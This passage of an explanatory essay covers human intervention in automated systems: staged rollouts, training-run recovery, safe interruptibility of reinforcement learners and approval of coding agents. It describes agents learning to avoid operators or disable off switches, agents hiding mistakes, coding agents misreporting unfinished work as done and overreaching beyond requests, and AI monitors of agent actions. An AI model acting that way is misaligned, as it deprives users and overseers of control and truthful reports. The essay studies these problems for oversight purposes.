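Between 2018 and 2022 the number fell by 73% and the duration by 82%. Liu and colleagues say this doesn't establish causation, though CAPA was Google's main investment in reliability at the time. They could not run a randomised trial because customers would not have tolerated it. Google also introduced CAPA in stages, so no single date separates the periods before and after it.

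CAPA's results are only partly an argument against human intervention, because several of the near misses Liu and colleagues describe began with faulty software. In one, a bug changed the intended settings of every data centre network at once, and other programs immediately tried to apply them everywhere. The limits let only a few changes through, on equipment that was carrying no traffic, and the backlog set off an alarm. The results support checking every change, whether a person or a program requests it.

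### When the automation is wrong

That bug illustrates the usual objection to replacing people with automation, which is that a program can misconfigure every machine in seconds, while a tired engineer might misconfigure one. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* recounts how the company changed a caching setting for all of YouTube and disabled the site for 13 minutes.

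The standard answer is to slow the automation down. Google Cloud makes changes in waves, starting with a few copies of a service. A program compares the changed copies, called canaries, with unchanged ones. It waits long enough for slower problems to appear, and pauses or reverses the change if the canaries do worse. Later waves are larger, and a whole rollout typically takes a week. No new wave starts at night or at the weekend, when the responsible team is away.

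Changing a few servers first also gives operators more time to notice a fault. If traffic is steady, a fault that breaks every server for ten minutes causes as many failed requests as one that breaks 1% of them for nearly 17 hours.

But a staged rollout catches only faults that appear while it is under way. In June 2025, a large Google Cloud outage came from a feature the company had rolled out region by region. According to ByteByteGo's *How the Google Cloud Outage Crashed the Internet*, the faulty code ran only when it received a certain kind of policy data, and none had arrived during the rollout. Waiting longer between waves would not have helped unless that data had arrived. A rollout can also move on before a delayed fault appears. At Cloudflare, the first failures came an hour after the deletion, so half-hour pauses between waves would have been too short to catch them.

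Monitoring can fail together with the system it monitors. In one outage that Liu and colleagues studied, software removed many working network switches. The programs that should have detected the lost traffic ran on machines behind those switches, so they were cut off too and raised no alarm.

Automatic rollback can't restore deleted data that has no other copy, and it may not work if the fault has cut off access to the system. Software also can't stop a technician from unplugging the wrong cable, which has also happened at Google.

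### Separation of duties and the audit trail

An engineer who can change production alone is a risk even if she never makes mistakes, because she might be dishonest or someone might steal her password. Accountants deal with this kind of risk by separating duties, so that whoever requests a payment can't also approve it, and Google applies the same principle to production.

Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services* explains that someone other than the author has to approve most software and settings before they run. On services with the strictest controls, engineers have no standing access. They request it for a limited time, usually less than a day, and give a reason that a colleague has to accept. For the most sensitive services, even emergency access needs a second person. The only exception is when the normal controls have locked everyone out. Google keeps the keys for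 that situation offline in tamper-resistant hardware and records everything anyone types while using them.

Barrett and colleagues want equally narrow permissions for automated programs, which now include AI agents. Narrow commands also produce better records. If an engineer can only ask a proxy to install a particular settings file, the log shows exactly what she did and who approved it, whereas the log of a general session on the machine may show little more than that she connected. A determined insider can get around many of the tools that record such sessions, and even a complete transcript can be hard to follow.

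Barrett and colleagues write that an approval system has little value if people don't feel free to refuse requests. An engineer may not feel able to refuse a manager, they point out, or a colleague who is standing at their desk. They recommend auditing some approvals independently and letting staff refer doubtful ones to a security team afterwards.

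## Interventions during the training of AI models

Training a large AI model can take months on thousands of chips, and engineers can stop the run or change its settings at any time. Like a manual fix to a live web service, such a change outlasts the problem that prompted it, because all later training builds on it. Its effects are harder to judge than those of a web service fix, because few teams can afford to repeat the run without the change to see whether it helped.

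### How a run works, and why it stops

A language model learns by predicting text. At each training step, the chips process a batch of text and calculate the loss, which measures how far the model's predictions were from the real text. Software called the optimizer then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the loss smaller. The learning rate sets the size of these adjustments. A long run has hundreds of thousands of steps.

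The chips share the work of each training step and have to finish it together, so one broken chip can stop them all. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) calculates that if each machine fails about once a year, a job that needs 16,000 machines will fail about 44 times a day. Meta's Llama 3 run, on about 16,000 chips, had 419 failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours.

To avoid starting again from the beginning, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model and everything else needed to continue. After a failure, the run resumes from a checkpoint and repeats the steps it lost. Suppose that each save stops training for a time δ, that the software saves once every T, and that failures come once every M on average. A failure wastes half an interval on average, so the share of time lost, not counting the restart itself, is about

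δ/T + T/(2M)

The share of time lost to saving and repeated work is smallest when the interval between saves is T = √(2δM), where δ is the time a save takes and M is the average time between failures. Foreman measured a save of about 24 seconds for a model with 20 billion parameters. With a failure every three hours, the best interval would be 12 minutes, and saving and repeated work would take up about 7% of the time. Engineers can set this interval before the run starts.

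The loss can also go wrong when all the hardware works. It normally falls slowly, with some noise, but occasionally it jumps in what engineers call a loss spike. Most spikes pass within a few steps, but sometimes training diverges, meaning the loss keeps rising and the model stops learning.

### Training by hand at Meta

Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, on 992 chips between November 2021 and January 2022. It then published the 114-page logbook of the engineers who kept the run going. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) summarises what the engineers did.

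At least 35 times, engineers responded to a hardware failure by pausing the run, testing the machines, removing the suspect ones and resuming from the last checkpoint. They replaced more than 100 machines in two months. Because they replaced far more machines than they made manual restarts, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the run also restarted automatically at least 70 times.

When the loss diverged, the engineers lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. They had planned to raise the rate over the first 2,000 steps and then reduce it steadily, but they made a number of changes to it during training. They also learned to pick safe checkpoints by looking at a scaling factor that keeps very small numbers from being rounded to zero, and at whether the signals in the model's last layer shrank or grew after that point.

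The engineers also made more experimental changes. Early in the run, they lowered the cap on the size of each update from 1.0 to 0.3, which helped. They tried a simpler optimizer, but the model soon stopped improving and they switched back. Resetting the scaling factor fixed some divergences but not others.

These interventions probably saved the run, since the loss recovered after the engineers lowered the learning rate. But they also had drawbacks. *OPT-175B*, a page of notes on the run, estimates that the job was running only 52% to 59% of the time. Anyone who followed the original plan would also get a different model, or perhaps no working model. If another team's model turned out better, nobody could tell how much of the difference came from its design and how much from the engineers' decisions during the two runs.

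*Interactive Training* (2025) argues for intervening and presents software that lets people or AI agents adjust a training run in progress. The paper concedes that different experts may make different changes and get different results. The software therefore logs every intervention so that others can repeat the run, although the log does not show which changes mattered.

The effect of an intervention is especially hard to work out when a team makes several changes at once. During early attempts at training Arcee's Trinity Large model, parts of the model stopped receiving work and the loss stopped improving. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), single fixes helped only for a while, so the team, short of time, applied six at once. A bug set the weight of one fix to zero, so it did nothing. Someone who knew only that the six together had worked might have credited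 that fix along with the others.

Restarts alone need not make a run hard to reproduce. Restarts split the run described in *OPEN-1B* (2026) into seven segments. After each one, the team checked that digital fingerprints of the repeated steps matched those from the previous segment.

### Automatic recovery

ByteDance, the company that owns TikTok, has automated most of what Meta's engineers did about hardware faults. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, a system that checks network connections every 30 seconds and chips more often. It detects a lost chip within 10 seconds, whereas waiting for the training software to time out takes about 10 minutes. If the fault clearly belongs to one machine, ByteRobust replaces it with a spare that is already warmed up.

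If the cause is unclear, the system follows a fixed sequence. It tests the hardware, then retries the run in case the fault was temporary, and then undoes the latest change to the training code. If the run still fails, the system reruns a small version of the job on groups of machines to find one that is making calculation errors.

The system can find the faulty machine in two rounds. With 24 machines numbered 0 to 23, for example, it first puts them into six groups of four neighbours. If machine 13 is faulty, the error appears in the group 12, 13, 14, 15. The system then groups the machines by their remainder after division by six, and the error appears in the group 1, 7, 13, 19. Only machine 13 is in both groups. The method assumes a single faulty machine, which Wan and colleagues found to be the usual case.

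When a job hangs, ByteRobust may remove a group of eight machines without looking for the exact cause, although only one or two are faulty. On a job with 1,200 machines, losing six or seven healthy ones wastes little computing time compared with leaving the rest idle during a long diagnosis.

Wan and colleagues report that a three-month job on 9,600 chips spent as much as 97% of the elapsed time on productive training. This is far above the estimate for OPT-175B, which used about a tenth as many chips, but the two figures come from different calculations and different generations of chips. The 97% also counts any time when the job was making progress through its data, even if the model was learning badly.

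People still stopped training jobs often. Over three months, ByteDance recorded about 55,000 incidents, and 17% of them were deliberate stops to change code or data. ByteDance's ByteRobust system makes urgent changes at once. It holds other changes until the next failure, so that they need no extra stop, or for 24 hours if nothing fails. It also records changes in a database so that engineers can trace them later. In a test with 16,384 chips, applying new code without rebuilding the whole job took 65 seconds instead of nearly 13 minutes.

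The hardest hardware faults occur when chips give wrong answers without reporting an error. The standard diagnostic tool caught only 70% of these at ByteDance, and engineers once needed more than eight hours of testing to find the machines responsible. The tool once removed a lock that had kept the chips' clock speed steady, and the speed then dropped, slowing the training run.

### Retries at night and at weekends

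*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a smaller study by the company Lablup, directly compares automatic and manual recovery over 73 days of training on a cluster of 504 chips. The median downtime was 1.9 hours for the 4 recoveries by automatic retry and 3.3 hours for the 17 manual ones. The manual recoveries took from almost no time to 53 hours, and the long ones included failures at night or at weekends.

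Four cases are too few to establish much, and two of them took 3.25 and 9.65 hours because replacement machines had no valid software licence and could not join the job. The comparison also favours the automatic system, which Lablup makes. A temporary fault may disappear on the first retry, but if every retry fails, a person has to repair the fault, and that repair counts as a slow manual recovery.

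Lablup also reports that 4 of 12 series of automatic retries got training going again, compared with 13 of 104 sessions that people started, or 12.5%. But a series can include many attempts, and about 4 of the 61 individual retries worked, or 7%. One series failed 30 times in a row, and without it the rate would be about 13%, almost the same as for people. Automatic retries probably helped on this cluster because they started after about 11 minutes at any hour, not because each one was more likely to work.

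Thirty identical failures suggest that a retry system needs a rule for giving up. Lablup proposes waiting longer after each failed retry, and calling an operator immediately when an error code indicates a fault that a restart can't fix. Foreman's system stops after two attempts that fail to complete a single training step. One evening in May 2026, a job on that system stopped producing output after step 37. After 30 minutes, the system killed the job, replaced one machine without evidence that it was at fault, and restarted the job. Training reached step 296 before the job's time on the supercomputer ran out. Replacing the machine may have fixed the problem, or restarting alone may have been enough.

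### Telling a harmful spike from a harmless one

After a loss spike, an engineer must judge whether the run is in trouble. Harmless jumps are common, and lowering the learning rate after each one would be tampering. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open language models, counts the spikes that occurred while training its largest model, which has 375 billion parameters. In the first of two phases, half of the spikes on the path to the final model lasted four steps or fewer. One single-step jump was about 15 times the usual fluctuation, and training continued unaffected.

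Test scores can also mislead engineers. Partway through the training of a smaller K2-Horizon model, its scores on two benchmarks fell by about 28 and 15 percentage points, though the loss did not spike. By the next test, both scores were higher than before the drop. An engineer who had rolled the model back after the drop would probably have credited the rollback with the recovery.

The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes 16 small dips in the loss in each phase of training. The team traced them to duplicate documents at roughly the same place in each portion of the data, checked that the dips had no measurable effect on training, and left them alone. Two larger spikes at the start of the run came from faulty data, such as a long text that repeated a single word fragment.

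K2-Horizon's engineers set a rule in advance for when to roll back the largest model's training run. Every half hour, a program checked the recent loss, which was normally about 0.9 late in the first phase. It sent the run back to a checkpoint only if the loss had stayed above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and gone above 1.2 at least once. A looser test only triggered a notification to the engineers. The rule worked like a control chart, except that its limits were fixed and the engineers had to reset them when the normal loss changed. In the second phase, on new data, the average loss was still 1.01 after 50,000 steps, so the 0.97 limit would have been useless.

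### When going back is not enough

*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) found that skipping the batch of text that set off a harmful spike only postpones the next failure by a few steps. It also cites an earlier finding that batches that had set off spikes did not do so when researchers replayed them from other checkpoints. A spike therefore seems to depend on the model's state as well as on the text.

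One episode in the K2-Horizon run fits this explanation. Near step 199,555 the loss jumped from 0.9 to about 18, and the run resumed from step 199,500. Five of the next six attempts to reach step 199,538 spiked at almost the same place. Engineers then went back to step 196,000, and the run passed the trouble spot, but new spikes appeared about a thousand steps later. The run resumed more than 40 times from one checkpoint there and got through only after another, deeper rollback.

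The engineers had set no limit on these repeats so that they could identify which checkpoint needed attention from a cluster of failures. With a limit and an alarm, they could probably have done the same while wasting less computing. During the run, they went back beyond the latest checkpoint 40 times, once by more than 4,000 steps, about 1% of the total.

Small corrections at the moment of a spike may come too late. *EnergyCal* (2026) replayed two spikes 14 times in total, changing a single optimizer update each time, and prevented neither. Its full method, which corrects updates throughout training, improved results. Two spikes are a small and deliberately chosen sample, but the result supports building stability into the training method rather than relying on a well-timed intervention.

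Many recent teams have designed their training to reduce the need for manual intervention. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers two mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the model. The team capped certain internal values at 10 throughout training to remove extreme ones. When a spike occurred, a program returned training to a slightly earlier point and temporarily stopped updating the router in step with the rest of the model. This added negligible computation. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports only one isolated spike in its whole run, and attributes this to detailed monitoring that helped engineers find the causes of instability early.

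These methods reduce the need for people to intervene during a run, but people had to discover them, often through runs that failed. At Argonne National Laboratory, Foreman's attempts to train a model with 80 billion parameters broke down within 14 steps under three optimizers. Retrying would not have helped, because a limit on numerical precision at that size caused all the failures. Increasing the learning rate more slowly and capping updates fixed the problem.

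### How interruptions change what an agent learns

A training run on fixed text can return to a checkpoint and reuse the same data. In reinforcement learning, however, a model or robot (the agent) tries actions and learns from the rewards, so it produces much of its own data. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) points out that each update changes the experience the model collects next, so an error can affect later learning. These runs have become very large. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one that used about 10,500 chips for four weeks.

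If an operator interrupts the agent itself, the interruption can become part of the experience it learns from. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and an operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside. If those trips earn nothing, outdoor work earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the operator only wanted to keep it out of the rain. In a worse case, an agent might learn to disable its off switch.

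Orseau and Armstrong's solution starts by treating an interruption as a forced action. During the interruption, a separate set of instructions determines the robot's actions, and the robot learns from the results as if it had chosen those actions itself. Whether this removes the problem depends on the learning algorithm.

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms. Both keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step they move the estimate towards a target:

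Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward the robot has just received, s′ is the situation it is now in, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning uses the best action available in the new situation, whatever the robot does next. This makes it an off-policy method, which can learn the value of one way of behaving while the robot follows another. Sarsa is on-policy. It uses the action the robot actually takes next, so it learns the value of the robot's real behaviour, including any interruptions.

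This example adapts one of Orseau and Armstrong's, with γ = 0.5. Indoors, the robot can sort boxes for a reward of 0.9 and stay there, or carry a box out to the yard for a reward of 1. In the yard, it can carry another box back for 1 or walk back empty-handed for 0. Without interruptions, the robot does best by always carrying, which is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or 2. Sorting once and then carrying is worth 0.9 + 0.5 × 2, or 1.9.

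Now an operator interrupts half the visits to the yard and makes the robot walk back empty-handed. Q-learning's target for going out is still 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, because the best action in the yard is still worth 2. The lost reward lowers only the estimate for walking back empty-handed, which was never a good choice. Sarsa's target is 2 when nobody interrupts but 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 when somebody does. The average of 1.75 is already below the 1.9 for sorting, so the robot starts to stay indoors. The table shows the estimates once learning has settled.

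| Algorithm | Interruptions in the yard | Going out | Sorting | What the robot prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | None | 2.0 | 1.9 | Going out |
| Q-learning | Half of visits | 2.0 | 1.9 | Going out |
| Sarsa | None | 2.0 | 1.9 | Going out |
| Sarsa | Half of visits | 1.7 | 1.8 | Sorting |
| Safe Sarsa | Half of visits | 2.0 | 1.9 | Going out |

In this example, Sarsa starts to avoid the yard once the operator interrupts more than 30% of visits. Orseau and Armstrong's modified version, Safe Sarsa, fixes this by calculating the target from the action the robot would have chosen by itself, rather than the one the operator forced on it.

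Ignoring interruptions can reduce the robot's reward. While the operator interrupts half the visits, going out actually earns the robot about 1.67, less than the 1.8 it would get from sorting all the time. The designers accept the lower reward so that the robot has no learned reason to avoid the operator.

The proofs also come with conditions. An agent can't learn what to do in a situation where it is always interrupted, so the off switch must sometimes fail during training, though less and less often. In one proof, the switch works with probability 1 − 1/log(t + 1) after t steps, which is about 93% after a million steps. For Q-learning, designers can make failures much rarer, but the agent then learns more slowly in the situations where people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the reward correctly describes the task, and they left open whether their result extends to policy-search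 methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Most reinforcement learning on language models now uses such methods.

Later researchers have extended the work to several agents learning together, where interrupting one also changes what the others experience. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) addresses the problem for drones and cites a mathematical model that separates the action an agent selects from the one it carries out.

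Robotics researchers often want robots to learn from interventions, which is the opposite of safe interruptibility, because an operator who takes control may be showing the robot that it made a mistake. *UniIntervene++* (2026) reviews several such methods. One treats the operator's actions as examples to copy. Another, called RLIF, counts the start of each intervention as a negative reward, so the robot can learn from a clumsy operator as long as they step in at the right moments.

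The right approach depends on why the operator intervened. Stopping a robot because of rain provides no information about the quality of its work, but grabbing the controls just before a collision does. RLIF also gives the robot an incentive to avoid interventions. This is useful if the robot can avoid them only by working better, but dangerous if it can also avoid them by hiding its mistakes or getting out of the operator's reach.

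## Human approval and interruption of AI agents

When an AI agent works on someone's files and accounts, that person has to decide how closely to supervise it. Most evidence on how people do this comes from coding agents, because programmers were the first to use agents in large numbers.

### How a coding agent works

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools for tasks such as reading files, editing them and running programs. Suppose a programmer asks one to fix a broken login page. The model requests a file, the software around it returns the contents, and the model uses them to choose its next action. This one instruction can lead to dozens of actions, such as searching the code, changing a few lines, running the tests and changing the lines again, before the model judges the task finished or stops to ask a question.

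The programmer can have the agent pause before each action, show the proposed command and wait for approval, but this requires the programmer to stay at the keyboard. The programmer can also let the agent run, watch its progress and interrupt if it goes wrong. An interruption halts the agent, usually so that the programmer can give it new instructions. A third option is to leave the agent to work and review the finished code afterward.

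Reviewing the code does not reveal everything the agent did. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose a password, without leaving a trace in the code.

Some supervision also happens before the agent starts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at Microsoft. Besides watching and reviewing, the developers set limits in advance, such as a list of things the agent must never delete, and worked out a plan with the agent.

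### Approval fatigue

People who face a long series of approval requests tend to stop reading them, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its widely used coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

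A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. If 99 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve about 99% of them. Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, so users are willing to refuse the agent. But a plan describes a whole approach in ordinary language, and a user may reject it just because they prefer another approach. The gap between 3% and 39% is therefore weak evidence of how carefully people read individual commands.

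Better evidence comes from a controlled study in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to use a coding agent. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated check, in which a separate AI model judges whether an action is dangerous or goes beyond what the user asked for. The check blocked 89% of the commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%.

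| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the tester and the check to approve each command would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers caught just 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed.

The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain the decline, but testers who approved everything quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts.

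### How far the tester study goes

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published these results when it made the check the default for many customers. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so none of their own code was at risk. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. A programmer whose own database was at risk might well have read the prompts more carefully. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often programmers catch dangerous commands in their own projects.

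The check's 89% also depends on the commands used, which were all clearly dangerous. In March, Anthropic had tested the check on 52 real actions in which its agent had gone further than an employee wanted. The check missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Some of the actions were included because an employee had refused them, so people had already caught at least some of what the check was tested on.

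In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed change without meaning that it could overwrite the shared history of the code. The check has to infer what the user meant. The user's own knowledge of this is private information, like the professor's broken leg, but it helps only if the user reads the approval prompt.

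The check rarely stops harmless work. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, then out of 10,000 actions the check would stop about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones, so most of its blocks would be mistakes. These mistakes do little harm, because the agent can usually find another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

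Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the check. The comparison is limited because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

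Anthropic's own advice is more cautious than the headline comparison. Anthropic said in its March report that the check was an improvement for people who had switched off all prompts, but arguably a step back for anyone who read each prompt carefully. It called the check "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". In August, Anthropic still recommended that people themselves review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

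People did much better in an independent experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven actions.

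Several differences could explain why this is so much higher than 13.6%. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, in plain language. More than a third of the actions were overreach, so participants saw it often, whereas Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones. The overreach was also milder. For example, most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many users would welcome.

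Fewer prompts did not make Yan's participants stricter. In a second group, an AI model let 8 routine actions through and referred the other 10 to the participant, including all the overreaching ones, of which participants blocked 53.9%. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and blocked only about 40%. They could have chosen "never", but in 81% of cases they told the assistant to ask them each time. When it asked, they approved two thirds of the overreaching actions. The sessions were too short to show whether fewer prompts over a day would keep people more alert.

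### Why approvals and interruptions can both rise

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reported how people's supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval prompts in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

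Users seem to become both more and less trusting, but the two trends are compatible. A user who approves each action can stop the agent from editing the wrong file by refusing at the prompt, which does not count as an interruption, while a user who has turned prompts off has to interrupt the agent.

Suppose people interrupt 1% of turns in sessions with prompts and 21% in sessions without them, and all sessions have the same number of turns. If sessions without prompts go from 20% to 40% of all sessions, interruptions rise from 5% to 9% of turns, even though nobody behaves differently in either kind of session. The real gap between the two rates may be smaller, in which case something else must also have contributed.

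Anthropic suggests two other possible influences: experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and some early approvals may reflect the fact that prompts were on by default rather than caution. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been different to begin with from those who gave up after ten.

Most interruptions had little to do with danger. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical information or corrections (32%). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Some users interrupted because they had all the help they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves.

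The intervention rate can also fall because the agent has improved. Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. A user who interrupts more often may be supervising better.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside check on these figures, using almost 18,000 sessions, mostly from Claude Code, whose logs open-source developers had agreed to publish. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. They objected after the agent had stopped about ten times as often, in another 45.7% of turns, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure.

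The agent can also stop to ask a question. Anthropic found that Claude Code did this more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues, however, concluded that agents rarely stop to ask for clarification. Questions may be rare and still outnumber interruptions, which are also rare.

### What people do in practice

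Anthropic interprets its figures as a sign that experienced users monitor the agent actively instead of approving each step. Surveys partly support this. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, and 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

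Developers who gave their agents more freedom also approved actions without close review more often, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards, such as restricting what the agent could access. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that people who watch closely pay less attention to prompts, but they leave this for others to test.

People's accounts of how they handle prompts fit approval fatigue. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent to save time. Most still paid more attention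 when a request was to write or delete files or gain extra privileges.

Reviewing code carefully does not seem to make developers careful about approving commands. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. That difference could easily be due to chance. Programmers can reread a code change later, but at a permission prompt they have to predict a command's effects in the middle of other work.

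Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. This gives little reason to expect that warnings alone will make people review actions more closely, though it does not show that hearing about problems causes less careful review.

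Approving without close review can also be sensible. If the agent asks to run a familiar test for the twentieth time, the user gains nothing by studying the command.

People may watch agents less closely than the surveys suggest. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that the 17 developers they interviewed rarely monitored agents live, and mostly glanced at the logs when they did. The developers tended to give agents small tasks that finished quickly, so there was little to watch. Some said redirecting an agent partway through didn't work well, and it was better to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when agents were less capable and people trusted them with shorter tasks.

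Live supervision can help, but it strains the supervisor. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examined agents that operate websites through the screen and can fall for manipulative designs. People who supervised an agent live avoided more of these traps, often by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected. But they had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its rapid actions on the screen. They became less aware of the traps, found the work more tiring and felt less in control. The display showed what the agent was doing but not why, so many had to guess its reasons.

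Reviewing finished work avoids this problem but creates others. The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study found unfamiliar code slow to read, and they had to recheck all of it after each correction in case the agent had changed something else. Some took shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent had followed its plan or that code was correct if it passed its tests. In Wu and colleagues' survey, half the developers said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

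Operators can't safely rely on an agent's own summary instead of checking its work. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 real sessions and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 23% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its work, for example by calling a task finished when it wasn't. In 38%, it had broken an explicit instruction.

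About 90% of the episodes took extra effort from the developer or reduced their trust, but caused no irreversible damage. The logs showed a resolution in only 9% of episodes, and in 91% of those the developer had needed to correct the agent explicitly. The 91% figure is limited evidence that agents need human correction, because it covers so few episodes and because Tang and colleagues counted a problem only if the developer objected. They would therefore have missed most problems that an agent noticed and fixed by itself.

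### Google's operations agents

A bad command can do far more harm on Google's live services, where it could affect millions of people, than on a programmer's laptop. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes how Google now lets AI agents act on those services under controls similar to those that Zero Touch Prod places on engineers.

One agent, called AI Operator, responds first when an alarm goes off. It examines logs and recent changes, identifies a likely cause and chooses a remedy, such as sending traffic away from a failing group of servers. It can apply the remedy without approval for minor incidents, but an engineer must approve critical operations. The agent then waits to see whether the alarm clears, and investigates again if it doesn't. If it can't find the cause, or the situation is outside its limits, it calls an engineer and passes on everything it has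 found.

AI Operator cannot change the live services directly. It sends each request to a separate control system, which simulates the change, confirms that it relates to an open incident, and checks for other changes under way. If the risk looks too high or the service is behaving unusually, the control system withdraws the agent's permission to act alone and sends the request to an engineer for approval. The same fix might go ahead automatically on a quiet night but need approval at a busy time.

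Engineers can also halt the agents without judging each action. An emergency control that Google calls the "Red Button" can pause every action in progress, block new ones, or remove the agents' permission to act without approval across all services.

Under these arrangements, people make only a small number of important decisions. That should reduce approval fatigue, since an engineer who gets a request knows that something about it is unusual. The engineer also sees more than the proposed command, because AI Operator displays its reasoning and the evidence it used. New agents need human approval for everything they do at first. They are allowed to act alone in particular situations after their remedies match those that experts have confirmed as correct for past incidents.

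Google has published less about how well this works. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but don't report how often its remedies were right or engineers refused them. Their clearest measured result is for a tool that only suggests a likely cause. In controlled comparisons, engineers who received its suggestions brought incidents under control 10% faster on average.

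They also argue that trying to preserve engineers' skill at manual intervention is counterproductive in systems this large, and that engineers should concentrate on designing the limits within which agents work. But Bainbridge's warning about lost skills is a reason to preserve that skill, because Google still relies on engineers to handle new kinds of incident and those its agents can't diagnose.

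## Why operators intervene anyway

Programmers who interrupt an AI agent often have a good reason, such as seeing that it has misunderstood the task. Other operators may also be right to intervene, because they have information the system lacks or because the automation works badly. But people also step in because they have lost trust in a system that performs better than they do, because doing nothing feels wrong, or because they expect to be blamed if they leave it alone. Anyone who wants fewer interventions has to know why they happen, since telling operators to trust a faulty controller will make the plant run worse.

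### Controllers in manual mode

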